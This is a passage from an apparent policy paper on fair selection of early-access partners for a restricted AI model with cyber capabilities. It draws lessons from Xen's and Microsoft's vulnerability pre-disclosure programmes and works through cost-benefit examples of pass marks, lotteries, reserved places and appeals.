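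Besanson's evidence on the second condition, which matters most for who gets access, is weak. He points only to the inclusion of Google and Microsoft among the partners. This shows that Anthropic did not keep out every competitor, but both companies had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and both sell its models, so they are poor examples of rivals without influence. Besanson also writes that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a direct competitor in foundation models. Testing his condition requires listing everyone with a comparable need and checking who is missing, which the paper does not attempt. Oracle, for example, runs a large cloud business but was not among the named partners.

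Besanson acknowledges these limits. He calls the figures for individual companies illustrations under stated assumptions, not measurements, and recommends judging a programme again at each release. His paper is strongest on the developer's motive. It gives good reason to examine Anthropic's choices but can't establish whether the motive affected them.

The public evidence on the 2026 programmes is therefore consistent with selection by merit, the familiarity effect, and favouritism towards customers and investors. No published test can rank these three explanations. Neither Anthropic nor the US government published usable criteria before choosing its first users, so neither can demonstrate that merit decided. The commercial ties among Anthropic's launch partners are weak evidence of favouritism, because the largest of those companies were strong candidates anyway. The organisations that Anthropic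 considered for its 150 places in June and turned down would be the most revealing cases.

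## Rules that keep selection to its criteria

A gatekeeper that sets its procedure before choosing who gets access has less room for favouritism, and it creates the records outsiders need to check for it. For more than a decade, the Xen Project and Microsoft have both decided which firms hear early about flaws in their software. Like a restricted model, this information helps defenders repair a program and attackers break into it.

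### The Xen Project's list

Xen is free software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones, which cloud companies rent out. When someone reports a flaw in Xen, the project's security team sends the details and a fix to a list of organisations before publishing them. In 2012, hosting companies qualified for the list only if they were large.

*Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) gives the security team's account of how this went wrong that spring. The team sent members the details of a serious flaw on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. On 28 April one member asked for more time, and the team refused. The member then claimed more support from other members than it had, and pressed the employers of some of the team's people, without success. Thirteen hours before publication, it turned to the discoverer's employer. The discoverer then asked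 for a delay, and the team agreed because its policy let the discoverer set the date.

Xen published the flaw on 12 June, six weeks late. In the Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, a team member blamed the delay on "large and powerful corporations" with slow update processes. By 3 May, people outside the list had heard of the problem and begun asking about it. The delay did some good by accident, because in May the team discovered that its original fix was incomplete and replaced it.

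During the same period a public cloud provider asked for early information, and the team judged it too small to qualify. George Dunlap, a Xen developer, argued that list members should decide how long a flaw stays secret only if they are all software vendors, with no hosting companies or other service providers. Longer secrecy helps the providers on the list and hurts those left off it, so members could easily vote for their own convenience. He thought such voting favoured large firms and incumbents, and that many countries might consider it illegal.

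The project then consulted its community. *Security discussion* (2012) set out the options and three criteria for comparing them: risk to users, fairness and administrative work. It also proposed a useful test of fairness, that any disadvantage should depend as far as possible on something the affected firm can change. A small host can choose to set up a security team, for example, but not to be large. Beulich (2012) defended one advantage on similar grounds, arguing that a provider that takes the trouble to build directly from Xen's source code deserves earlier notice than one that waits for a packaged version.

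The Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results* breaks down the poll's 33 votes as follows, leaving out the few voters with no opinion.

| Who hears before the public | Excellent | Happy | Unhappy | Terrible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who help write the fix | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Software vendors | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Vendors and a strict subset of users, chosen by size for example | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
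| Vendors and a wide set of users | 11 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The wide list won by only a few votes, but the breadth of its support is stronger evidence in its favour. Most providers of every size supported or acquiesced to it, while the strict subset's main supporters were large service providers.

The Xen Project changed "large hosting providers" to "public hosting providers" in its security disclosure policy and stopped requiring that a vendor's product be widely deployed, according to its *Security disclosure process discussion update*. Its lead developers approved the new policy unanimously, and the project told providers in *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013) that they might now qualify "regardless of your size".

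The Xen Project's *Security policy* now defines a genuine service by criteria that outsiders can check. A paid service counts as genuine if people are buying it. A free project with two or three developers who each work three or four hours a week will very likely qualify, while one person working a few hours a month probably won't. Size still matters for organisations that only use Xen themselves, which need about 300,000 virtual machines to qualify.

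Since 2015 the Xen Project has required organisations to apply on a public mailing list, where its security team also posts its decisions. It wanted community members to be able to add information about an applicant (Xen Project, 2015). Applicants can appeal, and the team is not allowed to accept an incomplete application from anyone.

Small firms were slow to join after the criteria opened to them. The policy's change history shows one new member in the 15 months after the rules changed, then 27 in the six days from 26 September 2014, many of them small hosting companies. The change history doesn't explain the rush, but eligible firms evidently don't apply just because a rule allows them to. A gatekeeper that wants small applicants has to tell them that they qualify.

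The list now has about 75 entries and is public. Large companies are not guaranteed a place on it. The project removed Intel in 2015 after a membership review, under a rule that lets the team consult hardware makers when a flaw concerns them. It removed Google in 2018. The change history records no expulsion for a leak, though that may only mean the team could not trace one.

### Microsoft's programme

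The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) began in 2008. It gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products shortly before the monthly updates that fix them, so the companies can prepare protections for their customers. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that the program has about 100 members.

Microsoft publishes its entry requirements. An applicant must sell security products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, write its own protections and sign a non-disclosure agreement. It may not sell tools for attacking networks, including penetration-testing tools. It must also show that it can protect the information and disclose any duty to report flaws to someone else. An earlier version of the rules, which Microsoft called "objective, measurable, and tailored", lacked the last two conditions.

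Microsoft might want such rules because of leaks. In 2012, code for attacking a Windows flaw leaked before customers had time to protect themselves. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers from Microsoft's security team, which narrowed the search for the source to the programme. *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member, and removed it for breaching its agreement.

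The 2025 case was much less clear. Attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. Some experts suspected a member, but Microsoft did not disclose what its investigation found. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) quotes a spokesman citing "multiple working theories on the cause".

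Microsoft kept the Chinese members but stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China has required this since 2021, with a deadline of 48 hours. Members in these countries now get a general description of the flaws six hours before each update. Other members get at least 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones that share threat data get five days.

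This restriction also affects firms that never leaked anything. It is still a reasonable custody rule, because an honest firm cannot promise secrecy if its government can demand the information. Microsoft described the restriction in terms of the legal duty to hand over information and did not name China, so the same rule would apply to any country that passed a similar law. But it would not say which companies it had restricted, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated them all alike. Xen's list has no such condition and includes Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360. Microsoft removed Qihoo 360 from its own programme after the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, according to Red Hot Cyber.

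Microsoft names its partners on a public page, where it also reserves the right to decide membership "in its sole discretion". A refused firm can therefore compare itself with the criteria but cannot insist that Microsoft follow them. A programme for restricted AI models needs both Xen's stronger protection against arbitrary refusal and Microsoft's wider range of ways to limit a member whose custody is in doubt.

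### Published criteria, a pass mark and a ranking

The first recommendation in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, is to publish the criteria and the process. Published criteria let a firm judge whether it is worth applying, which it can't do under the US government's secret framework. They also stop a gatekeeper from inventing reasons afterwards. But a rule written in advance will sometimes exclude an applicant that deserves access. The gatekeeper can allow a few exceptions, as long as it records the reason for each before the firm gets the model.

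Xen's process shows that the criteria can be easy to prove. An applicant sends one email linking to public pages that show what it sells, that it uses Xen and how outsiders can report flaws to it. A formal certificate costs small firms almost as much as large ones, so a gatekeeper should accept several kinds of proof of custody and ask only about the staff and machines that will use the model.

Custody works best as a pass mark, with the firms that pass ranked by how much harm their access would prevent. Security beyond the mark earns no extra credit, so a large firm cannot raise its rank by collecting more certificates. A pass mark also suits the evidence, because gatekeepers can only roughly estimate the chance of a leak.

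The pass mark ignores differences in leak risk among the firms that pass. If a leak would cost $5 billion, as in the earlier example, and the pass mark is a 0.5% chance of a leak, each admitted firm adds at most $25 million in expected leak costs. Suppose one firm would prevent $60 million of harm with a 0.5% chance of a leak, and another would prevent $50 million with a 0.1% chance. The ranking puts the first firm ahead, although its net value is $35 million and the second firm's is $45 million. Such a mistake can cost at most $25 million. A stricter mark would lower that limit but exclude more small firms.

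### Drawing lots

Scores near the cut-off are rarely accurate enough to justify choosing one firm over the next. A gatekeeper can instead draw lots among firms that are good enough, so that a reviewer's acquaintance with one of them doesn't affect that choice. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have all drawn at random from research proposals above a minimum quality. Funders also say that drawing lots reduces the time reviewers spend deliberating.

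A lottery among all applicants who meet the minimum standard can pick a clearly weaker applicant over a stronger one. For example, a chain of clothes shops could get early access ahead of the maker of a major operating system. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a common design that avoids the worst of these results, in which the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest.

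This design has a weakness at the edges of the middle group. If two firms share a draw for one place, each has a 50% chance, but a slightly higher score could bring a third firm into the draw and leave each with a one-in-three chance. Reviewers and lobbyists would then concentrate on scores near the edges. A gatekeeper can reduce the problem by letting the chance of winning rise gradually with the score. It should also announce the method in advance and use a random number it cannot control, such as the result of a public lottery.

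The draw also allows a fair measure of what access does. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a later difference in how many flaws they fix is due to the model or to chance. Mosk had to use Chinese firms as his main comparison, although they publish flaws under different rules. A draw would provide a better comparison, which could include small firms. The gatekeeper would need every applicant to agree beforehand to report the same figures whether or not it wins.

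### Reserved places and shared access

A programme can reserve some places for small maintainers, such as volunteer projects whose code many other programs use. This helps offset the burden of applying and the familiarity effect, which both work against small projects. Applicants for these places must still meet the custody requirement, and the gatekeeper should include any parent company's staff and revenue when measuring an applicant's size, so that a conglomerate can't qualify through a small subsidiary.

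A place reserved for a small project may displace an applicant who would prevent more harm. If the small project would prevent $30 million of harm and the displaced firm $38 million, the loss is $8 million. Accepting that loss is worthwhile only if the scores underrate small projects by at least that much, or if the gatekeeper learns something that improves later choices. Maintainers may also be too busy to use a place. Anthropic planned to begin its credit fund for open-source security with a few larger pilot grants, which probably suit organised foundations better than a single volunteer.

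Shared access gives one early-access place to an organisation that serves many others, such as an information-sharing centre that hospitals or banks run together. The centre's specialists would use the model and send members only warnings and patches. Anthropic's work with security vendors follows the same principle.

Giving one shared centre access can bring a large gain where direct access for each organisation makes no sense. In the earlier example, a rural hospital group would prevent only $1 million of harm with the model and would have a 1% chance of leaking it. If 300 such groups each had direct access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. A single centre serving all of them, with a 0.5% chance of a leak, would add $25 million in expected leak costs. It could prevent up to $300 million of harm. Even if three-quarters of that overlapped because the hospitals use the same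 software, the remaining $75 million would exceed the expected leak costs and justify giving the centre a place.

The centre would also hold a list of its members' unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. It might give priority to the members that pay the largest fees. The gatekeeper could give the centre a place only if it publishes its order of work and bases that order on how many patients or customers each fix protects.

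### Reasons, appeals and an independent selector

A gatekeeper that must give each refused firm a written reason has to have a reason, and the firm learns what to improve. Xen's team goes further and promises that, once a security flaw is public, it will disclose any controversial decisions it made in private. An access programme could do the same when an early-access window ends.

An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision. It also has to be quick, because winning early access is no use once the model is public. The gatekeeper can hold back a few places for appeals or, if a firm wins too late, give it a place in the next round. Some refusals will rest on intelligence that officials can't share with the applicant, and an independent reviewer with security clearance could check those.

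A selector without commercial ties to the applicants would have no large customers to please. The selectors' employers need the same independence, because in the Xen dispute the member that wanted a delay put pressure on those employers. A panel could consist of people who work for neither the developer nor any applicant, and the developer could pay it a fixed fee regardless of whom it picks. The developer could still reject a firm on custody grounds, but would have to do so in writing.

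Independent experts are scarce, since many people who specialize in software security work for companies that would apply. A panel of them would also know less than the developer about how applicants have used its public models. The developer could give the panel the same usage data on every applicant, but there would be none for firms that have never been customers. An independent panel removes one source of bias but still needs good tests for those firms.

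### Expiry and the date of wider release

If early access expires, members have to qualify again. This prevents an early invitation from becoming a permanent advantage, as it could when Anthropic moved its Project Glasswing members into a new tier without fresh approval. Microsoft handles renewal in two ways. Ten days after each monthly update, MAPP members must report on the information they received, and 30 days after it they must report which flaws they protected customers against. Members that don't meet the programme's requirements risk suspension or expulsion. In a related programme for antivirus makers, Microsoft requires an independent test from the past 12 months and reviews applications monthly.

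Reports on use suit restricted models better than yearly tests because they show whether a firm is fixing flaws and cost small firms less. Losing access at renewal can still interrupt repairs, so a firm that loses its place should have a few weeks to finish the work it has begun.

Partners also have a financial reason to want a longer window. In the earlier example of security vendors, each extra 30 days of exclusive access was worth about $8 million in sales to a vendor. Fixing the date at the start leaves less to lobby for. Xen's secrecy period usually ends two working weeks after it notifies the list. In January 2026, more than 13 years after the dispute, Xen also closed the gap that the lobbying member had used. The security team now controls any late change to the date once the list has the details, so members gain nothing by pressing the discoverer.

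A restricted model's release date cannot be as firm as a software fix's, because release also gives the model to attackers, and its safeguards may not be ready. The gatekeeper can instead announce a date for wider release that holds unless the model fails a named safety test, with the result judged by someone who gains nothing from delay. Xen also publishes a flaw at once if attackers are already using it. Similarly, the gatekeeper could end the restriction early if attackers can already get an equally capable model.

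### Targets, gaming and time

Publishing the partners' names tells attackers which organisations to target for theft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Xen and Microsoft do publish the names of organisations that receive early details of security flaws, but those organisations hold details of particular flaws for a few days or weeks, while a partner may be able to use a restricted model for months. The risk justifies only a delay in publishing the names, and many partners will announce themselves anyway. A gatekeeper can publish the number of partners by size and sector at the start and the names when early access ends, and give an auditor the full list in the meantime.

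Firms will also adjust their applications to whatever the criteria reward. That does no harm if the criterion is, for example, better login security, but it is a problem if firms exaggerate how much harm they prevent. Xen reduces such exaggeration by accepting only evidence on public web pages, where customers and competitors can see it. A gatekeeper can also save its thorough checks for the firms that are close to getting in. A determined cheat may still pass. Hangzhou DPTech signed Microsoft's agreement and then broke it, so a programme also needs ways to trace leaks.

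The objection about time is the most serious, because defenders lose protection every day that reviewers deliberate. Both older programmes avoid most of the delay by approving members before there is anything to share. When someone reports a new flaw, Xen already knows whom to tell. The companies that handled Meltdown and Spectre had no agreed list, so they had to decide whom to tell while writing the fixes. A standing register of approved firms would let an AI developer do most of the vetting before it has a model to restrict.

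Some firms can't wait for the ordinary selection process, such as the maker of an operating system in which the model has just found a serious flaw. The gatekeeper could admit a few such firms immediately, with access that expires after 30 days unless they win a place through that process.

### Fifty places and 400 applicants

In an invented example, a gatekeeper has 50 places for a restricted model, and 400 organisations on its register have applied. The gatekeeper has published a limit of 0.5% on each applicant's chance of a leak. It also requires each applicant to prevent at least $25 million of harm, because the expected cost of a leak could otherwise exceed the benefit.

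Reviewers find that 260 applicants meet the pass mark. Two scorers then estimate how much harm each applicant would prevent, without seeing its name, revenue or parent company. The gatekeeper ranks the applicants by their average estimate and fills the places in that order.

| Step | Organisations considered | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected harm prevented | All 260 that passed | 25 |
| Best remaining shared bodies | 15 | 5 |
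| Best remaining small maintainers | 40 | 5 |
| Draw among the next 48 in the ranking | 48 | 12 |
| Held for appeals | Refused applicants | 3 |

The other 353 applicants get a written reason for their rejection. Of these, 140 failed the custody check, 177 ranked too low and 36 lost the draw. Those that failed the custody check are also told what to fix. An applicant can appeal its custody result or score, but not the draw. If no appeal succeeds, the three places go to the next names drawn. The five shared bodies can send results to hospitals and water companies that failed the custody check.

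The draw gives up some expected benefit. Suppose 48 firms enter it, with scores evenly spaced from $40 million down to $28 million. The top 12 average about $38.6 million and the whole group $34 million, so choosing the top 12 appears to prevent about $55 million more harm than drawing 12 at random. If only a third of the differences in score reflect real differences between firms, the true loss is about $18 million. That is less than 1% of the programme's benefit if the whole programme prevents about $2.3 billion of harm.

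The work is affordable but slow. Suppose each custody check takes two hours, each scorer spends two hours on each of the 260 firms, and the 83 firms that are chosen or enter the draw each get a further five-hour check. The total is about 2,250 hours, which would cost about $340,000 at $150 an hour and take 20 reviewers almost three weeks. They would miss a thirteen-day window if they started when the developer announced the model, but if they worked through the register beforehand, only the draw and the appeals would remain.

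With 50 firms at the pass mark, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. The gatekeeper would therefore log each partner's use and mark the findings it sends them so that it could trace a leak. Each place would expire after six months or when the developer released a new restricted model, whichever came first.

A single round would reveal only large effects. Suppose firms like these fix 20 serious flaws on average during the window, with a standard deviation of 10. Comparing the 12 winners with the 36 losers would give the gatekeeper an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about nine extra fixes. Pooling the results from four models would give it the same chance of detecting an effect of about five.
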